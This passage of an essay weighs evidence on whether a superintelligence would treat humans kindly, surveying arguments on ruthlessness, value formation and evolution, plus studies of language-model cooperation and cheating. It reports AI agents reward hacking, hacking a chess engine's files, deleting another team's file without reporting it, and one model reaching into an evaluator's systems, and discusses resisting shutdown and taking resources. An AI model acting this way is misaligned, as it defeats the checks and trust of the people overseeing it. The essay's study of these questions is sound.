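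A third measure is more relevant to danger. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measured how much of its ability a model uses to pursue a goal someone gives it. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements of the blocks' heights that contained random errors. They first tested how well the model could estimate a height when that was its only job, and calculated from this how tall a tower it should be able to build. They then scored its actual tower on a scale where 0 is what random choices would achieve and 1 is full use of its ability.

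Most models scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, among the newest models in the study, came closest to 1. The score is roughly the coherent share in Sohl-Dickstein's product, so multiplying it by a model's ability would estimate how effective the model is. We could not use that estimate to predict what the model would do with a goal of its own.

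Sohl-Dickstein said it would be a warning sign if intelligence and coherence started to rise together. Mazeika and colleagues' measure showed them doing so in early 2025, but Ajayi and colleagues' measure still did not in mid-2026. For the farmland question, the most relevant kind of coherence is probably the ability to complete a long plan. Several commenters on RobertM's post point out that AI companies are working hard to improve this ability, since customers have little use for an agent that loses track of a job halfway through. The companies are succeeding, and AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which they could not do when Sohl-Dickstein ran his survey.

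## Asking what causes the trait and whether an AI would share the cause

Iron ships, like wooden ones, float because the hull pushes aside a weight of water equal to the ship's own. In 1800, when practically every ship had a wooden hull, someone who knew no physics might have predicted that an iron ship would sink. A pattern carries over to a new kind of case if its cause does, however different the new case looks. Without that cause, a resemblance between the cases gives no reason to expect the same result.

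In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) applies a strict version of this rule to a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in an AI's abilities after which the AI no longer behaves well. He imagines a carmaker whose cars sometimes explode because the company used landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn almost nothing from those explosions, even though their own cars have fuel tanks that might catch fire.

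Dropping evidence in this way returns a forecast to what it was without that evidence. If humans are kind because of something an AI would lack, it does not follow that the AI would be cruel.

Usually we are unsure of the cause. If *q*ⱼ is the probability that cause *j* explains a trend, and *t*ⱼ is the probability that a superintelligence would share that cause, the chance that the cause of the trend carries over is

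*q*₁*t*₁ + *q*₂*t*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*t*ₙ.

If two causes of a trait seem equally likely, and an AI has a 90% chance of sharing one and a 10% chance of sharing the other, the chance that it shares the actual cause is 50%. Adding a million people to the sample would change this figure only if they helped to tell the two causes apart. The formula assumes that the trait has a single cause, which is a simplification, since several probably contribute.

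### Possible causes of the human trend

Singer's explanation is that reasoning widens moral concern. It leads to the most hopeful prediction, that a superintelligence would be kind to humans even when it gained nothing by it. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) tries to reach a similar conclusion from premises that Bostrom mostly accepts.

Petersen starts from the difficulty of writing down a goal. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody can use because the machine has turned all the people into clips. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the machine has to work out what its final goal is. It needs a standard for doing so, but the standard can't be another goal, because that would then be its real final goal. Petersen proposes that the standard can be consistency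 among all the machine's beliefs and aims.

A consistent agent also has to cooperate with its future self. Petersen borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. She books surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic, but she knows she will be horrified when the day comes, so she has to hire thugs to carry her in. She is more like two people working against each other than one person with an odd taste.

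Software can copy itself, which blurs the line between a future self and a successor. Petersen thinks a machine would see an equally blurred line between itself and its predecessors, including the people who designed it. The designers' goals blend into other people's. A machine that tried to make all these goals fit together would be doing something very close to ethics.

Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. His argument has six main steps, so if they were independent and equally likely, each would have a probability of about 82%. The weakest step seems to be the one from the machine's successors back to its predecessors. An agent that wants paperclips has a reason to make its successors want them too, because that leads to more paperclips, but it has no such reason to adopt its designers' aims. Petersen also admits that the argument may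 fail for a goal simple enough to specify completely, such as making copies of one paperclip in an exact alloy and shape.

Dung agrees that a more intelligent agent should be better at moral reasoning but argues, much as Häggström does, that it would usually keep a harmful goal anyway. This is a strong reply if the agent's goals are already settled, but Petersen describes an agent that is still working them out. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether an AI becomes highly intelligent before or after its goals settle.

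Data on individual people are some evidence against Singer's explanation. If reasoning alone made people kinder, smarter people should be more agreeable and less manipulative, but on average they are neither.

Better reasoning might even lead an AI away from human values. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses arguments that we should doubt our moral beliefs because evolution shaped them for reasons unrelated to their truth. Philosophers disagree about these arguments, but accepting them may require drastic revisions to human values, and an AI that found them convincing might make those revisions.

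Byrnes traces human kindness to social instincts instead. In *Foom & Doom 2* he imagines watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. An observer without social instincts learns only facts, such as where to stand to get ice cream. Most people also react to Ahmed himself, perhaps with pity because he looks sad. A cleverer observer without those instincts would learn more facts about Ahmed but still not care about him. If he is right, a superintelligence would be kind only if its designers gave it something that worked like those instincts.

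Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar answer to people who share Sumner's hope. In *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that at least some humans grow kinder as they learn and reflect, but they call this "a contingent fact about us" rather than a law about minds. They distinguish what an agent wants from what it wants to want. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette but also want to stop wanting them. Similarly, people who grow kinder on reflection may already have wanted to be kind. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have strange wants of both kinds, so reflection would change it in strange ways too.

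An AI that wanted only to make tiny titanium cubes would get better at making them as it became smarter, but it wouldn't become kinder. Whether a real AI would start with wants this strange depends on how people train it.

Another possible cause is that a good reputation among equals is useful. That motive would protect humans only while they could help or harm a superintelligence. *Foom & Doom 2* says it is a mistake to expect an agent that gains from honesty in 95% of situations to be honest in the other 5% too, and that people make this mistake because their own social instincts seem natural to them.

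Honesty could also spread to the other 5% as a habit, if looking for safe chances to cheat took too much effort. Suppose one dealing in 100 offers such a chance, cheating then gains 10 units, and checking each dealing takes effort equal to 0.2 units. Checking all 100 would take 20 units of effort to gain 10, so it is better to be honest without checking. If a superintelligence could check each dealing with 0.01 units of effort, it would need only 1 unit to gain the same 10, and it would do better to cheat. Where habits of this kind explain good conduct, we should expect a superintelligence to behave worse than a clever human.

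Upbringing and culture may matter too. Clever people tend to spend longer in school, and they may absorb more of the morality that their society teaches. If so, a superintelligence would learn its morals thoroughly from its training. But people don't absorb everything they see. Byrnes points out that you are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone you admire does it, and less likely if someone you despise does. If upbringing works on children because they have an instinct to fit in, it may not work on an AI that has no substitute for that instinct.

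Finally, able people may be more generous because they lose less by helping. Let *w* be the weight an agent gives to someone else's welfare, *b* the benefit of helping that person and *c* the loss to the agent. The agent helps if *wb* > *c*. If *b* is 100 and *c* is 10, only agents with *w* above 0.1 will help. If greater ability cuts *c* to 0.1, a *w* of just over 0.001 is enough. But if *w* is zero, the agent won't help if it loses anything by doing so. The Swedish data give this explanation little support, because income did not explain why cleverer men gave more often.

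### Byrnes's argument for ruthlessness

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a dialogue with a fictional optimist. Unless researchers invent a way to prevent it, Byrnes expects an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be a ruthless sociopath, meaning an agent that lies, cheats and steals whenever it benefits, and does not care whether anyone lives or dies.

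The optimist says that nobody should expect a random mind to be a ruthless sociopath, since almost none of the humans and chatbots we know are. Byrnes asks how one would pick a random mind, given that minds don't appear out of nowhere. AI algorithms also differ from one another far more than humans do, and include simple route-finding programs, the game-playing system MuZero and large language models. He thinks expecting a future AI to resemble a chatbot because both are AI is like expecting a frogfish to resemble a human because both are animals. The objection to picking a random mind applies equally to pessimists who treat a superintelligence's goals as a random draw.

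Byrnes then asks how an AI could do something impressive without human help, such as founding a company and running it for years. Random actions would practically never succeed, so something must explain how the AI finds good ones. He thinks only two explanations work in practice.

One explanation is that the AI is a consequentialist agent, which picks actions by searching for those that bring about the outcomes it wants. Such an agent will use any available means unless somebody finds a way to exclude the bad ones. An AI meant to make a person happy might drug them, and an AI meant to avoid lying might only avoid getting caught lying. Real programs have found such loopholes. *Foom & Doom 2* mentions one that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing.

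The other explanation is imitation learning, training a system to produce what humans would say or do in the same situation. Byrnes argues that language models get nearly all their abilities this way. Most of the people they imitate are not ruthless, so the models are not ruthless by default.

*Foom & Doom 2* illustrates the claim with a difficult mathematical proof and partly invented numbers. An untrained model might have a 1 in 10^50 chance of producing the proof. Learning to predict human text raises this to 0.1%, and later training, which rewards good answers, raises it to 30%. The first stage doubles the probability about 156 times and the later training about 8 times, so imitation accounts for about 95% of the doublings. Byrnes himself estimates its share at 99%.

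Byrnes still expects a superintelligence to be ruthless because he thinks imitation can't take an AI far beyond what humans already know. Humans invented science and industry without being given training data, using the brains they already had in Stone Age Africa. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years to see whether they could do the same. They would have to learn from their own ideas, and errors would pile up unless something tested which ideas worked. He argues that any such test would have to be consequentialist, and that over the centuries it would dilute what the models had first learned from people.

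So either language models remain imitators and some other kind of AI becomes the first superintelligence, or somebody turns language models into full consequentialist agents. In February 2026, Byrnes thought the first outcome was more likely, but he predicts ruthlessness either way. His argument therefore depends much more on whether consequentialist search leads to ruthlessness than on his low opinion of what language models can achieve.

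### Replies from commenters

Humans are a counterexample. As one commenter pointed out, they plan well enough to build a civilisation, and most of them are not ruthless. Byrnes credits this to social instincts and says that an equivalent for AI probably exists but that nobody knows how to build it. He is not certain that it exists, because a person might need to grow up with a human body in a human community to become kind. He is therefore predicting only what will happen if AI companies make capable consequentialist agents before anyone solves this problem.

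Another commenter doubted that new learning must override what an AI learned from people. They argued that humans interpret new experiences through the values they already have, and often notice when success at a task conflicts with those values. A company could also keep training an AI's character as it learns, for example by devoting 5% of all new training to character, so that the share wouldn't shrink as the AI learned more. The commenter thought it more than 50% likely that good character would survive, though they were more nervous about superintelligence. Byrnes replied that open-ended learning needs some objective to guide it, and that enough training on that objective would gradually remove the niceness. Nobody has run such a process for long enough to know whether 5% would be sufficient.

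A third commenter compared AI training with human evolution. People who seemed like trustworthy allies did better, and this pressure produced people who mostly are trustworthy, because pretending to care about friends while waiting to exploit them is hard and friends tend to notice. Developers could put an AI under more pressure, because they can watch everything it does and run experiments on it.

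Byrnes thinks pretending is easy, since people keep two stories apart whenever they discuss a television character and then the actor. He suspects that lying tires people for emotional reasons. He also argues that selection can't favour a kind agent over a ruthless one, because the ruthless agent can copy whatever the kind agent does for as long as kindness benefits it. This seems to imply that humans should have evolved to be ruthless. He answers that evolution had no way to give people a direct desire for many descendants, and that humans are too poor at long-term planning to make good use of one.

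A superintelligence would not be poor at planning, so the human case is only weak evidence that the same pressure would work on it. The commenter expects the judges to improve along with the AI, partly because other AIs would do some of the judging. That might be enough, but only if the judges were trustworthy.

Byrnes also describes two results that would count against his view. He would definitely be confused if a company trained an AI only by rewarding success, with no imitation of human text, and it turned out not to be ruthless. He would probably be confused if heavy training of this kind made a model's written reasoning unrecognisable as any language and the model was still not ruthless. Either result would be much better evidence than another argument about humans.

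Some commenters objected that people need not be sociopaths to do terrible things, citing factory farming and the Belgian Congo. Byrnes replied that people do care about one another for their own sake. He predicted that more than 90% of mothers, alone in a blizzard with a dying daughter, would comfort her even though nobody would ever know. But he agreed that an AI could be callous towards humans without being a sociopath. So a superintelligence might still take the farmland even if he is wrong about ruthlessness.

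### People as examples of learning

Pope and Alexander Turner are more hopeful about the human evidence, although pessimists often cite Turner's theorem about shutdown. They argue that every person is a learning process that ended up with values, so researchers have billions of examples to study. People come to care about a particular friend or dog even though genes can't describe either one.

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, a research centre where Turner worked, describes how he and Pope think human values form. When you see a friend smile, your brain's reward system activates and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit or to tell a joke. Repeated rewards build up an influence on your decisions that becomes active in similar situations. Turner and Pope call such an influence a shard and think human values consist of shards.

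Turner and Pope want researchers to find out how this process works and then use it on purpose. They do not claim that it would make an AI kind automatically. No bird can lift a ton, but the principles that keep birds in the air also work for cargo planes. In the same way, whatever makes some people care about animals might work in a more powerful mind, even though most people care about animals rather little.

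Billions of people have had very different upbringings, so they are good evidence about how upbringing affects values. But they all have much the same inborn rewards, so they show little about how a mind with different ones would turn out. Byrnes thinks those rewards make people kind. Critics add that people learn to be considerate among others of roughly equal power, and that someone who had been able to crush all opposition since childhood might have learned something else. Parents are usually kind to babies, who have no power, but this may not count against the critics' argument, because parents may have a special instinct for it.

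### Evolution as a model of AI training

Pessimists often use evolution as a warning. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people then invented contraception. By analogy, training might favour helpful AIs and still produce one that wants something else. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Pope argues that human evolution provides very little usable evidence about advanced AI and that the way individual people learn is a much better guide.

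Pope's main reason is that evolution works on two levels. Genes set up a brain, the brain learns for a lifetime, and death erases what it has learned. He assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes only one per generation. Progress became vastly faster when culture allowed people to pass on some of their knowledge. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers train one large network directly and keep the result, so they have no similar loss of learning to recover.

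Contraception is a poor example for a related reason. Each generation learns its values from scratch, so Pope compares Stone Age and modern humans to two AI systems with different training. Contraception would be a good example if evolution had trained people in the Stone Age and those same people had then moved to a modern city.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith mentions another difference. Natural selection could not have made our ancestors want genetic fitness as such, presumably because they had no concept of it, whereas language models learn very early what people mean by honesty and harm. An AI can understand these concepts without caring about them, but Carlsmith thinks that learning them so early makes them more likely to shape its motives.

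The worry behind the analogy remains without it. *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals* points out that people's values also differ from whatever would maximise the rewards in their brains. Many parents would refuse a drug that gave them constant pleasure but made them neglect their children. So Pope's preferred comparison, individual learning, also suggests that an AI will not want exactly what its training rewarded. The difference could be harmless or even welcome, as it is for those parents.

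The analogy between evolution and AI training can also support the opposite conclusion. According to *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, if AI training resembles evolution, AIs should be much more likely to do what their training selected them to do. Because people can draw opposite conclusions from the analogy, it should not change a forecast much.

Pope was writing about AI as companies trained it in 2023. In *Sharp Left Turn discourse*, a response to Pope, Byrnes expects future systems to keep accumulating knowledge in a way that the models of the time could not, which would make them more like human civilisation. Pope thinks an AI that refines its own training data is riskier than one that only helps with research, because feedback might carry it away from human values, but he considers the risk manageable. If he is right about evolution, forecasters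 who relied on the evolutionary analogy should give up only the pessimism it added.

### Drives that come from being alive

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) applies similar reasoning to the drive to survive. Unlike a river that is drying up, a thirsty animal looks for water. Living things must constantly rebuild themselves or die, and natural selection eliminated those that did this badly. Competition for scarce resources then favoured selfishness and, in animals that live in groups, a desire for rank.

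A language model has no such history. Staff at the data centre keep the power on, and if the power failed, the model would stop without trying to restore it. Heylighen argues that people select AI systems for usefulness, which makes the systems submissive and prone to flattery. This claim goes further than that of Zador and LeCun, who denied only that intelligence brings a drive to dominate. If Heylighen is right, the histories of chimpanzees, empires and displaced species are poor guides to how an AI would behave.

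The same reasoning also rules out some comforting analogies. Elephants and humans developed compassion because they were vulnerable and needed their companions, and an AI is not vulnerable in that way. Heylighen still expects language models to have decent values because they absorb them from human writing. But human writing is also full of ambition, revenge and the fear of death, and a model could absorb those too. Training on people's feedback may suppress the worst of these traits, at least where people can see them.

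An AI could also seek power on someone else's behalf. Heylighen stresses that an AI gets its goals from its users, but Russell's coffee-fetching robot also got its goal from a user and still had a reason to stop people from switching it off. Heylighen's answer relies on the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of an action's countless possible consequences matter. No physical computer could evaluate them all, so he thinks that an intelligent agent needs a rich set of values to judge what is relevant, and that a pure paperclip maximiser could not work. That may be true of a perfect maximiser, but humans have taken land from other species without being able to evaluate every consequence.

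### Selection for intelligence itself

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) considers which goals would survive competition among AIs. The essay draws on the philosopher Nick Land and accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but argues that it would probably lose to rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake. Unlike those rivals, the maximiser would have to keep translating "paperclip" into new terms as its understanding of physics changed, and would have to resist every improvement to its own motives.

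The essay finds some support in human history. People evolved to explore the next valley and to compete for status, and some now map radiation from the early universe or pursue chess to the point of ruining their lives. As people became more capable, their goals became broader and more abstract. This is suggestive, but people still care a great deal about food and sex, and humans are again only one case.

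The argument's predictive power depends on the size of the handicap and the length of the competition. Suppose one AI's resources grow by 10% a year and a paperclip maximiser's by 9.9%. If they start level, the first has only about 10% more resources after a century and about two and a half times as many after a thousand years. A paperclip maximiser with a head start of a few years could win long before its handicap mattered. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* admits that an early winner might shut down the competition, but replies that staying in control of everything would still demand constant thought. However, an agent can do that thinking for the sake of making and protecting paperclips.

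Competition may not favour intelligence. A commenter observed that ants are very successful, and that huge numbers of simple programs might beat a few brilliant ones by copying themselves quickly and stealing useful tricks. The reply was that ants are not competing with humans for control of the world, and that humans could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. This is true of ants, which evolve slowly, but the commenter was imagining programs that evolve much faster.

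The essay lists results that would count against its argument, such as AIs keeping their original goals while modifying themselves, or agents with narrow goals regularly beating agents devoted to improving their own intelligence. Researchers could test for both on a small scale, which they can't do for most arguments about superintelligence.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* acknowledges that the selection argument, if correct, is not good news for humans. An AI that wanted above all to become more intelligent would have no use for a world full of paperclips, but it would need energy, materials and space for computers, and it could use our farmland for these.

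## Adding today's AI systems to the sample

Language models are clever agents that deal with humans all day and that natural selection did not shape. Many have been released since 2022, but we can't count each one as a new kind of mind, because models learn from human writing, which ties them to the human case. Developers then train them to behave well, so when a capable model behaves well, we can't easily tell whether its ability contributed to that behavior.

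### New cases or copies

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah, three researchers at Anthropic, propose thinking of an AI assistant as a character. A language model first learns to predict huge amounts of text, and to do this well it has to imitate the people in it, including fictional villains. Later training draws out and refines one character, the helpful assistant. On this view, someone who chats with the assistant is talking to something like a character in a story the model is writing.

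This would explain some odd behaviour. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, Claude once told employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie. The idea might also explain why narrow training can have broad effects, such as when a model that learns to write insecure code starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. As Envisioning summarises it, insecure code fits a dark character better than a helpful one, so the training changes which character the model plays.

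If this account is right, language models are closer to copies of the human case than to new cases. A kind assistant shows that a company managed to get a kind character from a model trained on human writing. This is weak evidence about minds in general, because the same model could have played a cruel character.

Models also resemble each other. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models ranked outcomes more similarly to each other, even across model families, probably because they learned from much of the same text. For illustration, if the correlation between the 23 models in that study were 0.3, the formula for effective sample size would count them as about three independent cases, and if it were 0.8, as about 1.2. A sample of strong models may therefore contain fewer independent cases than a sample of the same number of weak ones.

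Most language models treat people considerately most of the time, though they have no body, parents or social instincts. Before they existed, one could reasonably doubt that anything lacking these would do so. Their behavior suggests that imitation can produce considerate conduct without the instincts that Byrnes thinks make people kind. A superintelligence built from language models might be considerate for the same reason.

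As with humans, the number of cases that language models add to the sample depends on the question. All of them together may add only a fraction of a case if we ask whether minds in general tend to be kind. But each separately trained model is a case if the question is whether training on human text and then on good conduct produces good conduct, though these cases aren't fully independent because companies borrow each other's methods.

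### How human-like the models are

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which Carlsmith wrote before joining Anthropic, examines an argument from a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect present methods to produce AIs with a mix of strange drives that happened to lead to high scores in training. They argue that such an AI's ideal world would be worthless by human standards, and that a superintelligent AI could bring it about.

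Carlsmith finds the strange drives plausible but far from certain. Researchers can find recognisably human concepts inside today's AI models, and companies have not found it very hard to make reasonable assistants. But he also quotes one model's private reasoning about whether to cheat in a test, which kept breaking down into phrases like "disclaim marinade" and does not read like the thoughts of a person, or of anything one would trust.

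Carlsmith also complains that some pessimists count only bad news as evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened users and declared its love for one of them. Many people became more worried about AI as a result. Carlsmith says they should also become less worried when later chatbots don't act like this.

Suppose a new chatbot has a 30% chance of acting like Sydney if AIs are deeply alien, and a 10% chance if they are not. Seeing one that acts like Sydney then triples the odds that AIs are deeply alien. Each normal chatbot multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, so it takes four or five normal chatbots to offset one like Sydney. It would take more in practice because chatbots are not independent cases.

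Even an AI with alien motives might not be dangerous. Carlsmith compares it to an image classifier, which can mistake a gorilla for a school bus if someone carefully alters the picture, but it still does well on most new photographs. An AI with slightly wrong motives will behave strangely in some situations, but it would cause a catastrophe only if that behavior included seeking power in the situations that matter.

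Carlsmith thinks the danger from small flaws in an AI's values depends on what people ask of it. If they make it the unchallengeable ruler of the world, those flaws could be disastrous, as they could be in a human ruler. If they want an AI that follows instructions safely and lets them correct it, it may be enough for the AI to refuse certain actions, such as resisting shutdown. Someone whose idea of honesty differs slightly from ours is usually still safe to deal with. Carlsmith knows of no argument that this restraint is as fragile as perfect values would be, but he accepts that an AI searching hard for ways to reach a long-term goal might get around its own rules.

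Being human-like could itself be a problem. An AI works for a company that can copy it, retrain it or switch it off, and Carlsmith points out that this would be terrible for a human. If a model faithfully plays a human character, the most relevant comparison may be with people who were owned by others, and they often rebelled.

### Reasoning and cooperation

If intelligence makes agents more ethical, a model should behave better when it thinks for longer. Li and Shirado (2025) tested this in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, using economic games to compare models that answer immediately with models from the same company that reason first.

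In this version of the public goods game, each of four players contributes either 100 points or nothing, and the pot doubles before all four share it equally. A player gets back only 50 of the 100 points they contribute, but if everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200. In the dictator game, the model starts with 100 points and its partner with none. The table gives the results of 100 trials for each model and game.

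| Models, without and with reasoning | Paid into the pot, without | Paid into the pot, with | Share given as dictator, without | Share given as dictator, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% | 50% | 42% |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100% | 2% | 47% | 30% |
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% | 49% | 28% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | 93% | 41% | 32% |

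The reasoning models were less cooperative in every model family. This was also true in a prisoner's dilemma, where the cooperation rate was 95% for GPT-4o and 16% for o1, a reasoning model.

Li and Shirado also put models in groups of four to play the public goods game for ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average and groups of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of its contributions, and GPT-4o then contributed less. These results are some evidence against the prediction of McCluskey, who was more than 90% confident that the entities that dominate the world will cooperate.

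GPT-4o and o1 differ in their training as well as in how long they reason, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two. Li and Shirado ran a better test using GPT-4o alone. When they told it to reason in 15 steps, its cooperation fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by 58%.

But training matters too. Claude's behavior in the public goods game hardly changed when it reasoned, and DeepSeek's V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning. The gap in cooperation between V3 and the other non-reasoning models is about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and o1.

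Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback makes a model's first response generous, and that reasoning methods carry over a competitive outlook from programs that play poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The link to poker is speculative. A simpler explanation is that textbooks give keeping the money as the rational choice in this game, and a model that reasons for longer is more likely to treat the question as an exam problem. The points also have no value to a model.

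The dictator game is closer to the farmland question, since the partner can do nothing to the dictator. Every reasoning model gave less there, but the averages were still between 28% and 42%, and people typically give between 20% and 33%. So reasoning mostly lowered these models' giving from unusually generous to about the human level, which is less alarming than the fall in the public goods game.

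### The preferences of larger models

The models that Mazeika and colleagues tested also differed in their preferences. The researchers rated each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, then checked whether the models liked the outcomes with high ratings. More capable models tended to dislike coercive power, which depends on physical force, though there were exceptions. Models at all levels of capability moderately liked other kinds of power.

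That is good news for the farmland question, since taking land from people who depend on it is coercive. But GPT-4o's choices also implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more opposed to outcomes in which their strongest preferences had reversed. Whether wanting to keep its values makes an AI safer or more dangerous depends on whether those values are good.

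These answers came from questions that allowed only "A" or "B", so they may not predict what a model would do. There is some connection, since the largest models picked their top-ranked outcome more than 60% of the time when they could answer freely. We also can't attribute the dislike of coercion to ability alone, because developers train their models to refuse violent requests, and a more capable model may learn to refuse them better.

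### Cheating on tasks

When cheating is easier than doing the work, models sometimes get a high score without doing what the user wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code even though they knew users would object, and that disavowed such cheating when asked. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that the models understood the users' wishes but did not seem to share them. Myers and Everett's participants tended to overlook this difference between moral competence and moral motivation.

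In 2025, newer models seemed to cheat more. Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program far too strong for them. Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of its runs. The later o3 did so in 88%, for example by editing the file that stored the position of the pieces.

By late 2026 the pattern looked quite different. In December the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures for more of the 20 models.

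| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one scenario, a small version of the farmland question, someone asks an agent to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The file was in the way of the agent's task, so deleting it required no dislike of the other team.

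An optimist could reasonably point out that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models available and cheat very little. The ranking is imprecise because Gray Swan ran each variant only five times. The range for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, is 1.2% to 7.8%. But an error of that size could not explain the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%.

The gap may depend more on the developer than on the models' ability. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. A company with more money and skill can make its models more capable and also train their conduct more carefully, so capability and good conduct would go together even if neither caused the other. The ranking also depends on which behavior is measured. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that an attacker had hidden in their material.

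In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking exercises with explicit rules about what they could attack. Every model tried to break the rules some of the time, and there was no clear trend for more capable models to do so more or less often. When a mistake in the set-up made one exercise impossible, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. AISI concludes that the details of training, including training in good conduct, substantially affect cheating.

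*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) also found large differences among 13 leading models, at least one of which never took the available shortcuts. If greater ability pushed models strongly towards or away from cheating, we would expect these studies to agree on the direction. Models became much more capable between the chess experiment and Gray Swan's tests, but ability alone can't explain why newer models seemed worse in 2025 and better in 2026. The tasks and the training both differed, and by 2026 developers had known about the problem for more than a year.

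### Same model, different conduct

Some experiments change a model's behavior without changing its ability. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises with three sets of instructions. The strictest listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although eight models still passed some exercises by cheating and four cheated more after a warning.

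Other agents influence an AI agent's behaviour as much as its instructions do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) let agents see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate get away with it. On a new problem, 70% of these agents cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

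Vaid's experiments had 20,111 agents but only six models, so they are strong evidence about those six and much weaker evidence about AI in general. Still, the change from 2% to 44% is similar to the human record, in which people with much the same brains killed each other at very different rates in chiefdoms and in modern states. Anyone forecasting how a superintelligence would behave may therefore have to specify which people and AIs it would interact with, particularly if it consists of many copies working together.

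### Models that the public never sees

Gray Swan tests models that companies have released, and companies don't release everything they train. Developers can't be sure how a model will turn out, since shaping its character is, in Anthropic's words, "more of an art than a science". A model that does badly in its developer's own safety tests may never be released.

Holding back models that misbehave could bias the sample. Suppose half of all models cheat 5% of the time and half cheat 45% of the time, whatever their ability. Companies release all their weak models but, because strong models could do more damage, only the strong ones that cheat 5% of the time. Among released models, the weak ones will then cheat 25% of the time on average and the strong ones 5%. More capable models will seem to behave better, but only because companies held back the strong models that cheat more often.

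A superintelligence might go through the same screening, and then the trend among released models would be a fair guide to its behavior. But screening works only if tests reveal a model's faults before it can do serious harm, while the company still controls it and can hold it back.

### Why language models might deserve the most weight

The best argument for relying on today's AI systems is that a superintelligence may well be developed from them. It would then share their training text, their kind of network and many of their makers' methods. Under the causal rule for choosing a class, this matters more than the traits a superintelligence shares with people or apes, because we don't expect a company to build one by evolving animals. Steinhardt made a similar judgement, giving current AI ten times as much weight as humans and animals combined.

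Researchers can also do experiments on models that nobody could do on species. They can train two models that differ in only one way, or run the same model a thousand times in the same situation. This is a large advantage, because the evidence from humans and animals is weakest on causes. For example, we can't put chimpanzees and bonobos back on the same side of the Congo to find out whether food or intelligence made them different.

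Predicting a superintelligence's behavior from today's AI systems also requires less extrapolation than predicting it from crows, because these systems already do some kinds of intellectual work better than nearly all people. They are the only intelligent agents besides humans whose treatment of people we can observe at length and in conversation.

All this would justify optimism only about AIs whose makers train them carefully. The same class includes Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal also mentions research Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. Someone who gives this class the most weight would expect a superintelligence's conduct to depend heavily on who builds it and how.

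### Why a superintelligence might be too different

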